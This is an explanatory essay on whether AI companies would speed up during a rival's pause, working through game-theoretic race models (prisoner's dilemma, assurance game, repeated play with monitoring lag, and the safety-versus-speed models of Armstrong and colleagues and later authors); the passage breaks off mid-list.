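# Would an AI company speed up while its rivals are paused?

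## What it means for a company to use a competitor's pause

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models at any given time, known as frontier models. They compete for customers, researchers, computing hardware and the lead. Several of their chief executives have also said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. So a company sometimes considers a pause, which means temporarily stopping a stated part of its frontier work, such as training, testing or releasing a new model. A milder option is pacing, which means developing more slowly than the company could, so that safety work keeps up.

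When an AI company pauses, its competitors can pause too, carry on as before, or try to use the pause to gain ground. Fear of that last response is a recurring argument against pausing at all, and how much weight that argument deserves depends partly on the kind of pause.

### Four kinds of pause

When a company pauses unilaterally, a rival that keeps working, or even speeds up, breaks no promise. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 were unilateral. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation that August to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Every driver has accepted that rule, but Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to pause or slow down and that their restraint was ad hoc.

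A conditional pause rests on a conditional commitment, which is a promise to pause or keep a safeguard depending on what rivals do. The simplest form is "We will stop if the others stop." Such a promise binds only the company that made it, and only once the condition holds, so the company breaks its word if it races on after the others stop, but nobody does if the others race on. Real conditions are less clear. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) quotes OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does. It is hard to say how an outsider would establish that this condition had been met.

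A stated preference is weaker still. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would advocate pausing if he could be sure of every competitor doing the same. He answered "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but neither committed his company to anything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and Amodei's caveat that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

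When several companies agree to pause together, a company that keeps racing defects from the agreement. Even then, a breach can be hard to identify. Askell and colleagues point out that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and that a company can defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety. An agreement to halt pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, also leaves every signatory free to work on the later stages during the pause.

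Finally, the law can require a pause. A company that races on then breaks the law, whatever it has or hasn't promised. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But a national law doesn't apply abroad, so a foreign company that races on breaks neither a law nor a promise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the proposal, accordingly models states as the players and leaves companies out.

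### Carrying on and accelerating

Suppose one company stops training for two weeks and a competitor carries on with its planned schedule. The competitor gains two weeks on its rival without changing what it does. It accelerates only if it works faster than it would have if its rival had not paused.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast a firm would have moved if its rival hadn't paused. A product launch one month after a rival's pause proves little if the firm had already set the date. Better evidence would be that the firm moved a launch to an earlier date, enlarged a training run or dropped a planned test, along with some reason to attribute the change to the pause rather than to, say, a delivery of new chips.

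A firm could speed up in several ways. It could move computing power from customers or smaller experiments to one large training run, which would then finish sooner or produce a stronger model. It could release a finished model earlier than planned. It could also test less, which Askell and colleagues explain is tempting because safety work takes money and time that the firm could otherwise put into building a less constrained system more quickly. It could hire skilled researchers, perhaps from the paused company, since they are scarce and hiring them first keeps them from competitors. And it could make more use of its unreleased models in research, using them to write code and run experiments for developing their successors. Customers notice an early release at once, and news of hiring tends to get around, but a shift of computing power, a shortened test or heavier internal use of a model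 can stay hidden for months.

A firm that is already developing as fast as it can cannot speed up when a rival pauses. A pause also doesn't always increase the incentive to hurry. Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest between close front-runners, and they cite work on perpetual research races in which a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. On that reasoning, a leader could slow down if its pursuer paused, while a pursuer would see a chance to catch up if the leader paused.

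Researchers use these words differently, and the differences matter when applying a model's results to a company. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), each player chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk. Neither option is a pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, players choose between pausing and racing, where racing means continuing with standard safety measures. A player that carries on as before therefore counts as restrained in the RAND model but as racing in the other. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, however hard a company competes in everything else.

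### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its simplest models, two players each choose between two options, and a number called the payoff measures how good each outcome is for a player. The table shows one firm's payoffs. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
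| **Firm pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm races, prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 1 |
| **Firm races, assurance game** | 2 | 1 |

The outcome depends on the value of racing alone while the rival has stopped. If it is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of its outcomes. Here, that means racing alone beats pausing together, which beats racing together, which beats pausing alone. A firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. Joint racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

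Now let racing alone be worth 2, perhaps because the firm fears what it might build in a hurry. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each firm prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so there are two equilibria, and both firms like the joint pause better. What a firm does depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival pausing. Askell and colleagues state the general test, which is to compare the expected payoffs of the two options:

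- pausing yields 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- racing yields 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Pausing is better when 3*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above 1/2. At 1/2 the firm is indifferent. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing yields 3*p* and racing yields 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better by 1 at every value of *p* and trust alone doesn't change the firm's choice.

The two games lead to opposite responses when a rival has visibly stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other firm races, because racing earns it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In the assurance game, the other firm stops too, because the pause gives it the assurance it needed. But it has to believe that the pause will last and that it covers the work that matters. A halt to releases is weak evidence that training has stopped.

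The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs for a real company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a similar table with 2 for joint racing, and warn that only the order of their numbers matters. The order determines which game it is, but the threshold of 1/2 depends on the exact values. If the payoff for racing alone in the assurance game were 2.9, a firm would need to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. If the payoff were 1, it would need to be a little over 33 per cent sure.

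### Playing repeatedly, and finding out late

Companies do not choose once. They set their pace again every month, and each can respond to what the other did before. This can rescue the joint pause even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both firms follow a rule that game theorists call the grim strategy or grim trigger: pause as long as the other pauses, and after any defection race forever. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit of payoff next period. A firm that always pauses gets 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A firm that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later period, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good when

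3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, does the same calculation with payoffs of 5 for cooperating, 10 for a lone defection and 0 afterwards, and finds a critical discount factor of 1/2. Either way, only quite impatient players give in to the temptation to defect. But the argument requires that the firms not know which period will be the last. If they do know, they will race in that period, so neither has anything to protect in the one before, and they will race in that one too, and so on back to the start. An agreed pause with a fixed end date has this problem unless the firms still have something to lose from each other afterwards. Racing forever also remains an equilibrium, so a high enough *d* makes a joint pause sustainable but doesn't guarantee it.

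The threat also has to reach the defector, and as Abraham and colleagues note, punishment works only if a player can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating. Call the time between a firm's change of pace and its rival's discovery of it the monitoring lag, and let it be *k* periods. The defector now collects 4 for *k* periods before the payoff drops to 1. Pausing holds when

3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ, which simplifies to *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3.

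With *d* = 0.9, the left side is 0.349 after 10 periods and 0.314 after 11, so the pause survives a lag of at most 10 periods. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's value of 2 for joint racing, the limit falls to 6. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find, using a continuous-time model, that a longer lag makes breaking a pause more attractive.

The length of ten periods depends on what determines *d*. If a period is a year and *d* reflects ordinary financial impatience, firms could tolerate ten years of concealment, which is hardly a constraint. But Rasmusen shows that a constant chance of the game ending has the same effect as discounting. Secrecy therefore does more damage when companies expect the race to be decided soon. A firm that sees a 10 per cent chance each month that the race will end, with nothing left to play for, also has a *d* of about 0.9, but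 its limit is ten months.

Even a lag well inside the limit does harm, because it raises the trust a firm needs. Askell and colleagues remark that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, and the numbers above support this. Suppose each firm chooses at the outset between the grim strategy and racing throughout, with *d* = 0.9. If a firm learns of a defection after one period, two grim players get 30 each, a racer facing a grim player gets 13, two racers get 10 each, and a grim player facing a racer gets 9. This is an easy assurance game, because the grim strategy is the better bet if the firm thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that its rival has chosen it too. With a lag of ten periods, a racer facing a grim player gets 29.5, nearly as much as it would get by cooperating, and the grim player gets only 3.5 when facing a racer. The necessary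 confidence rises to about 93 per cent. The pause is still an equilibrium, but few executives could be that sure of a competitor.

### Why the choice of game is in dispute

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma that, on their reconstruction, advocates of racing usually have in mind. They think that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that coming first may not bring the dominance over everyone else that makes racing alone look so valuable. On their view, the table's payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high.

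*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, quantifies the disagreement. Suppose a joint pause is worth zero, winning is worth *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. If the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is *q*, racing alone is worse than pausing together when *qD* exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. A commenter objected that *W* may be enormous for an individual in charge, who could see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The objection seems fair. A larger *W* raises the threshold, and the game then depends on the private hopes of a few people.

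Abraham and colleagues find a similar threshold for countries, which face a prisoner's dilemma as long as the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm from riskier AI, and a coordination game once the harm is greater. *Racing to Ruin* places the switch for firms at the point where disaster risk outgrows the profit from further development.

In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, since within a single round both players do better without joint restraint. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where two safe players each expect 59 and two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair does better once the risk of disaster exceeds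 about 13 per cent. Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the players are equals. In one outcome they derive, which they call Subversion, the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

Public statements are not enough to show which of these games the companies are in. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements in January 2026 fit an assurance game. But a firm with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it would pause if they did, because it does best when they pause and it keeps going.

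## 2013 to 2019: the first models of an AI race

Economists modelled races between firms decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a patent race, several firms pay for research and the first to make the discovery takes most of the reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied a prize too small to support two firms to the end. They found that the follower drops out at once, however small the leader's head start, unless it can leapfrog the leader. A delay in observing rivals makes this possible, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the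 gap narrows.

These models suggest two dangers for a leader that pauses. A follower that would otherwise have given up may stay in the race, and both firms may work harder because the gap between them has narrowed. The second prediction has weak support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model in a laboratory and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the model predicted.

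The patent-race models also leave out the main reason for an AI company to pause. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in these models doesn't create a risk of disaster that all the firms share.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model built around that risk. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

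In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI, which would be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by cutting its safety level by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

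A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Enmity, *e*, is a company's loss if a safe rival wins divided by its loss in a disaster, both measured against winning. Suppose a company values winning at 100, losing to a safe rival at 40 and a disaster at −500. It loses 60 if the rival wins and 600 in a disaster, so its enmity is only 0.1, however keen it is to win. A company that takes the danger less seriously, and values a disaster at 0, has an enmity of 0.6, even though it is no more hostile to its rival.

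Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *D*. How careful can the leader afford to be? If it chooses safety level *s*, the second team has two options:

- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it needs a safety level below *s* − *D*, so its expected payoff is at most just under *s* − *D*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which gives the second team *s*(1 − *e*).

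Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level as *D*/*e*, capped at 1, because the leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, but its expected payoff from losing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to do so. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader takes complete precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

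The leader in this model always wins, but it still cuts its precautions because of a competitor that ends up losing. In the first example, the second team has a safety level of 0.2, so the leader would lose the race if it chose a level above 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such a point gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' last cut.

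### Competitors, enmity and information

The chance of disaster also depends on how much the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

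In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
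| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk in the model, and adding teams usually increases it. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also increases the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, might have won anyway, in which case cutting its precautions adds danger for no gain. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. The outcome is then risky only if the winner is weak, which means that every team is weak, and this becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are highly capable. Close finishes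 are still fairly common at values of *µ* that make it rare for every team to be weak.

There are exceptions to both patterns. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 55.6 per cent when teams know only their own capability to 41.7 per cent when they know both teams' capabilities. Complete ignorance is still never worse than either kind of knowledge. Extra competitors can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because they make a weak team less likely to win. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

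### If one company pauses

The model has no pauses, but its formula for two teams shows the effect of a change in the lead. In the table, company A starts 0.2 ahead of company B, enmity is 0.5, and one company pauses before both choose their safety levels. The pause is treated only as a change in A's lead over B.

| Gap when the companies choose | Winner's safety level | A's payoff | B's payoff |
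|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 0.2 (no pause) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A ahead by 0.3 (B paused) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A ahead by 0.1 (A paused) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Level (A paused) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ahead by 0.1 (A paused) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B ahead by 0.2 (A paused) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The effect of a pause depends on which company pauses. If the follower pauses, the leader can take more precautions, and both are better off. If the leader pauses and loses half its lead, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Safety research done during the pause could offset this increase, but if both companies' safety levels stayed where the table puts them, the research would have to remove a quarter of the danger to bring the risk back to 60 per cent.

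If B only halves the gap, it does worse than if it had left the gap alone, because it still loses and the winner takes more risks. B gains from A's pause only if it ends up more than 0.1 ahead, which means gaining more than 0.3 on A. With enmity of 1, however, B starts with a payoff of 0, because A's safe success is worth nothing to it, and any lead is an improvement. So in this model, a follower's willingness to exploit a pause depends on how much it minds losing compared with a disaster, and on whether the pause is long enough for it to get clearly ahead.

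By the same arithmetic, a follower can gain by withdrawing. If B withdrew, A could take complete precautions and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project would have much the same effect.

Real companies have a stronger reason to catch up than the teams in the model, which receive nothing until the race ends. An AI company earns money from each system it sells along the way, so a competitor that keeps working during a rival's pause can win customers even if it never takes the lead.

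Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described the leader's problem without equations. He argued that some of the work needed to control an advanced AI may be possible only once the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months, a developer eight months ahead could finish it and stay in front, but one three months ahead could not, and might lose the lead to someone less careful. He also argued that the more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and he expected open publication of algorithms and code to bring more competitors near the frontier. His view that a large lead makes a pause possible fits the formula *D*/*e*.

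But the formula captures little of how a pause would unfold. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't see another's choice and respond to it. A two-week pause and a permanent handicap are identical in the model if they change the lead by the same amount. B can't discover halfway through that A has stopped, and A can't resume early because B has sped up. Neither can promise to stay paused as long as the other does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a process over time could replace the single choice. Fudenberg and Koh make the same criticism, noting that questions about what firms observe and how they coordinate over time don't arise in a static race.

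The early literature therefore did not model responses and a shared disaster together. The patent-race models of 1983 covered delays and responses, and the AI model of 2013 covered the disaster.

### Why companies might fail to cooperate

In a 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI then, asked why companies that would all prefer safer AI might still fail to produce it, and what would make cooperation more likely. They didn't build a model of a race.

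Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that each of these reasons is weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer or a regulator may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. And a company can't pay for more damage than it can afford, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe.

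Competition weakens these incentives further. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its competitors can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. Once everyone has done so, each company holds roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a more dangerous product. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they don't race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

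Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. A stricter definition requires that each would do better by defecting *regardless* of what others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Their definition requires only that each would do better by defecting given what it *expects* others to do, so it also covers an assurance game in which each company expects the others to race. A visible pause could solve that problem.

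The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that it may not, since companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In that case, speed is worth less, and so is the chance to overtake a paused rival.

### When a rival has already stopped

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. They had investment in safety in mind, but the factors apply to pausing as well. In the payoff table for the two games, let *a* be a firm's payoff if both pause, *b* if it pauses alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. With *p* again the probability that its rival pauses, the test for pausing becomes

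*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The five factors are high trust (a high *p*), shared upside (a high *a*), low exposure (a high *b*), low advantage (a low *c*) and shared downside (a low *d*). In the assurance game, the threshold for *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if *a* rises from 3 to 4, *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, *c* falls from 2 to 1, or *d* falls from 1 to 0.5.

When a firm sees its rival pause and believes the pause is real, *p* is close to 1. The terms containing *b* and *d* then have almost no weight, and the decision depends mainly on whether *a* is larger than *c*. Suppose pausing alone would be a disaster for the firm, so that *b* is −5 instead of 0. At *p* = 0.5, pausing yields −1 and racing 1.5, so the firm races. At *p* = 0.95, pausing yields 2.6 and racing 1.95, so it pauses. A credible pause by a rival can therefore lead a firm to pause even when pausing alone would be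 very bad for it.

Shared upside and low advantage thus matter most at that moment. The upside depends partly on the reason for the pause. A competitor may benefit from pausing too if the company has stopped to investigate a danger that affects every advanced model and both can work on it, but may see nothing to gain if the company is repairing a fault in its own security. The advantage of racing alone is greatest between close competitors, and shrinks if customers would avoid a rushed model or a regulator would penalise the haste. Askell and colleagues also warn about companies that disagree about the danger. A less cautious company sees less harm in not reciprocating, and may treat a careful rival's pause simply as a chance to get ahead.

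Exposure and shared downside matter again if the firm doubts that the pause will last. A firm that can restart quickly has little exposure, because it loses only the time between its rival's restart and its own. A firm that would have to give up its computing hardware or lose its researchers has much more. Shared downside is the prospect of both companies racing again. The worse the firm expects that race to be, the more reason it has to join its rival's pause and help keep it going.

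When companies can respond to each other's moves, Askell and colleagues explain, trust depends on the probability that the rival will cooperate if the firm does and the probability that it won't if the firm doesn't. A firm whose rival has paused should therefore consider how its own decision would affect the rival's. If the rival will stay paused for a month whatever happens, the firm can use the month without provoking an earlier return. If the rival would restart on seeing the firm race, the advantage of racing alone lasts only until the rival finds out.

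When one company visibly trusts another more or less than before, the other has reason to do the same in return. A pause that competitors exploit could therefore make the next one less likely. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, because a company that retaliates at the first suspicious sign may start a cycle of declining trust over a misunderstanding.

They also suggest rewards for responsible companies, such as early access to the newest computing hardware, and point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. People generally regard it as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties. If that's right, companies that agree to pause together may need someone outside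 the industry who can punish a breach.

Askell and colleagues also recommend that companies become more open step by step, so that none has to expose itself all at once. In their earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but Askell and colleagues mainly want companies to show that they are keeping to responsible standards. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. An inspector who confirms that a company has stopped training a model may also learn how good the model is, and if competitors hear of it, they learn how close the race is. Secrecy is not a safe alternative either because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, hiding capabilities can undermine the trust that companies need to reach an agreement.

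## 2020 to mid-2026: uncertainty about a rival's progress, and races between countries

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, and each team chooses its safety level only once. Later models each dropped one of these assumptions, and most describe states instead of companies. No court can enforce a promise between two states, and neither state can pass a law that binds the other, so these models are a natural place to study what happens when a competitor is not bound by any agreement to pause.

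### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and can see the other's. In every period, each state waits, deploys the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploys a weaker version that it understands better. Each state below level 3 then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

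At level 3, deployment is safe and certain to work. Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and *e* if its rival wins, where *e* is the enmity, defined as in the 2013 model.

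When is an attempt worth the risk? Suppose a state that holds off for now expects to lose *L* in the end. An attempt has a chance *r* of ending the race one way or another, which includes a chance *h* of ending it in disaster. The attempt replaces an expected loss of *L* with one of *h* + (1 − *r*)*L*, so it pays when

*rL* > *h*.

Suppose two states are both at level 2, and the weaker version has an *r* of 0.5 and an *h* of 0.05. If both wait, each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so *L* is *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. With enmity of 0.3, *rL* is 0.075, which is more than *h*, so an attempt is worthwhile. With enmity of 0.2 or less it isn't, and both states wait until the technology is safe, provided the more powerful version is too dangerous to be worth attempting.

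A laggard at level 1, by contrast, will probably lose if it waits, so its *L* is close to *e*. The only version it can build is also more dangerous, because it is at the edge of the laggard's knowledge. With enmity of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.5, gambling is the better choice if the chance of disaster is below roughly 15 per cent. Stafford and colleagues calculate a threshold of about 17 per cent. Theirs is slightly higher because a laggard that waits may also suffer a disaster that the leader causes.

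How the gap between the states affects the danger of the race therefore depends on the enmity between them and on how good the laggard's technology is. If either is low, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If both are high, the laggard takes big risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A leader whose rival is taking such risks may also deploy early, to win before the rival causes a disaster.

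A leader's pause can therefore raise or lower the risk. Letting a desperate rival catch up could make everyone safer, which can't happen in the 2013 model because a race there is most dangerous when the rivals are level. But waiting in the newer model means delaying deployment. Knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the states do, so neither can stop its research or speed it up. A state that waits therefore resembles a company that delays a release while it continues training, not one that stops training.

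Safety improvements can also raise the overall risk. With enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if the chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent. If research brings that chance down to just under 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Similarly, a company that spent a pause making a dangerous type of model somewhat safer and published the method might encourage a competitor to release one sooner. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the overall risk.

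A leader might also offer a rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one type of technology and receives some of the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. When the rewards for leading are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

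### Luck, and knowing where a rival stands

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the 2013 model. Two states have randomly drawn capabilities, choose safety levels between 0 and 1, and get the same payoffs as the teams of 2013. But the higher score no longer guarantees victory. A state whose score is *G* above its rival's wins with probability

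1/(1 + exp(−*mG*)),

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *G* is 0.1, the chance of winning is 55 per cent when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one of 2013.

Decisiveness determines how strongly a close race tempts both sides to cut precautions. If two states know they are tied, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the cut. Each then settles on a safety level of 2/(*me*) or 1, whichever is lower. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

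| Decisiveness | Leader ahead by 0.2 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 28% | 33% |
| **20** | 64% | 80% |
| **Unlimited (the 2013 model)** | 60% | 100% |

The danger of giving up a lead depends on decisiveness, or how reliably a small edge wins. In the 2013 model, disaster is certain if the leader pauses until its rival draws level. With a decisiveness of 6, the same pause raises the chance of disaster by only about five percentage points, and at 4 or below, two level rivals take complete precautions.

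Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Frontier models seem closer to the second case, since companies mostly build them by refining and enlarging earlier ones. But customers can divide their business between several companies, so a company with a small edge in capability may not necessarily win the whole market.

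Luck also changes the 2013 finding that public knowledge of capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. As decisiveness falls, close rivals gain less by cutting precautions and quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival's capability responds much less to this fall, and keeps taking risks that it might drop if it knew how far behind it was. Even so, it is never more dangerous for states to know nobody's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own.

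The model also covers races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example during a test. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side bears the whole loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. With enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, they can take half the precautions they would take if only the winner's precautions mattered. AI companies are in a similar position, because each trains and tests its own models and any of them could have an accident.

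Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

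The case shows how overestimating a rival can lead to acceleration, but a country that learns that its rival is behind, or out of the race, doesn't necessarily slow down. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned that it was overestimating its rival. The American atomic bomb project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, yet it continued to take unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

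### Two states that can pause

A moratorium is one of the options in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Roussel and colleagues released in May 2026 as a preprint without peer review. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Four numbers, which both states know, describe their situation:

- The capability gap, *D*, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 if the states are level.
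- The winner's advantage, *W*, is between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *u*, is the amount of luck in the race.

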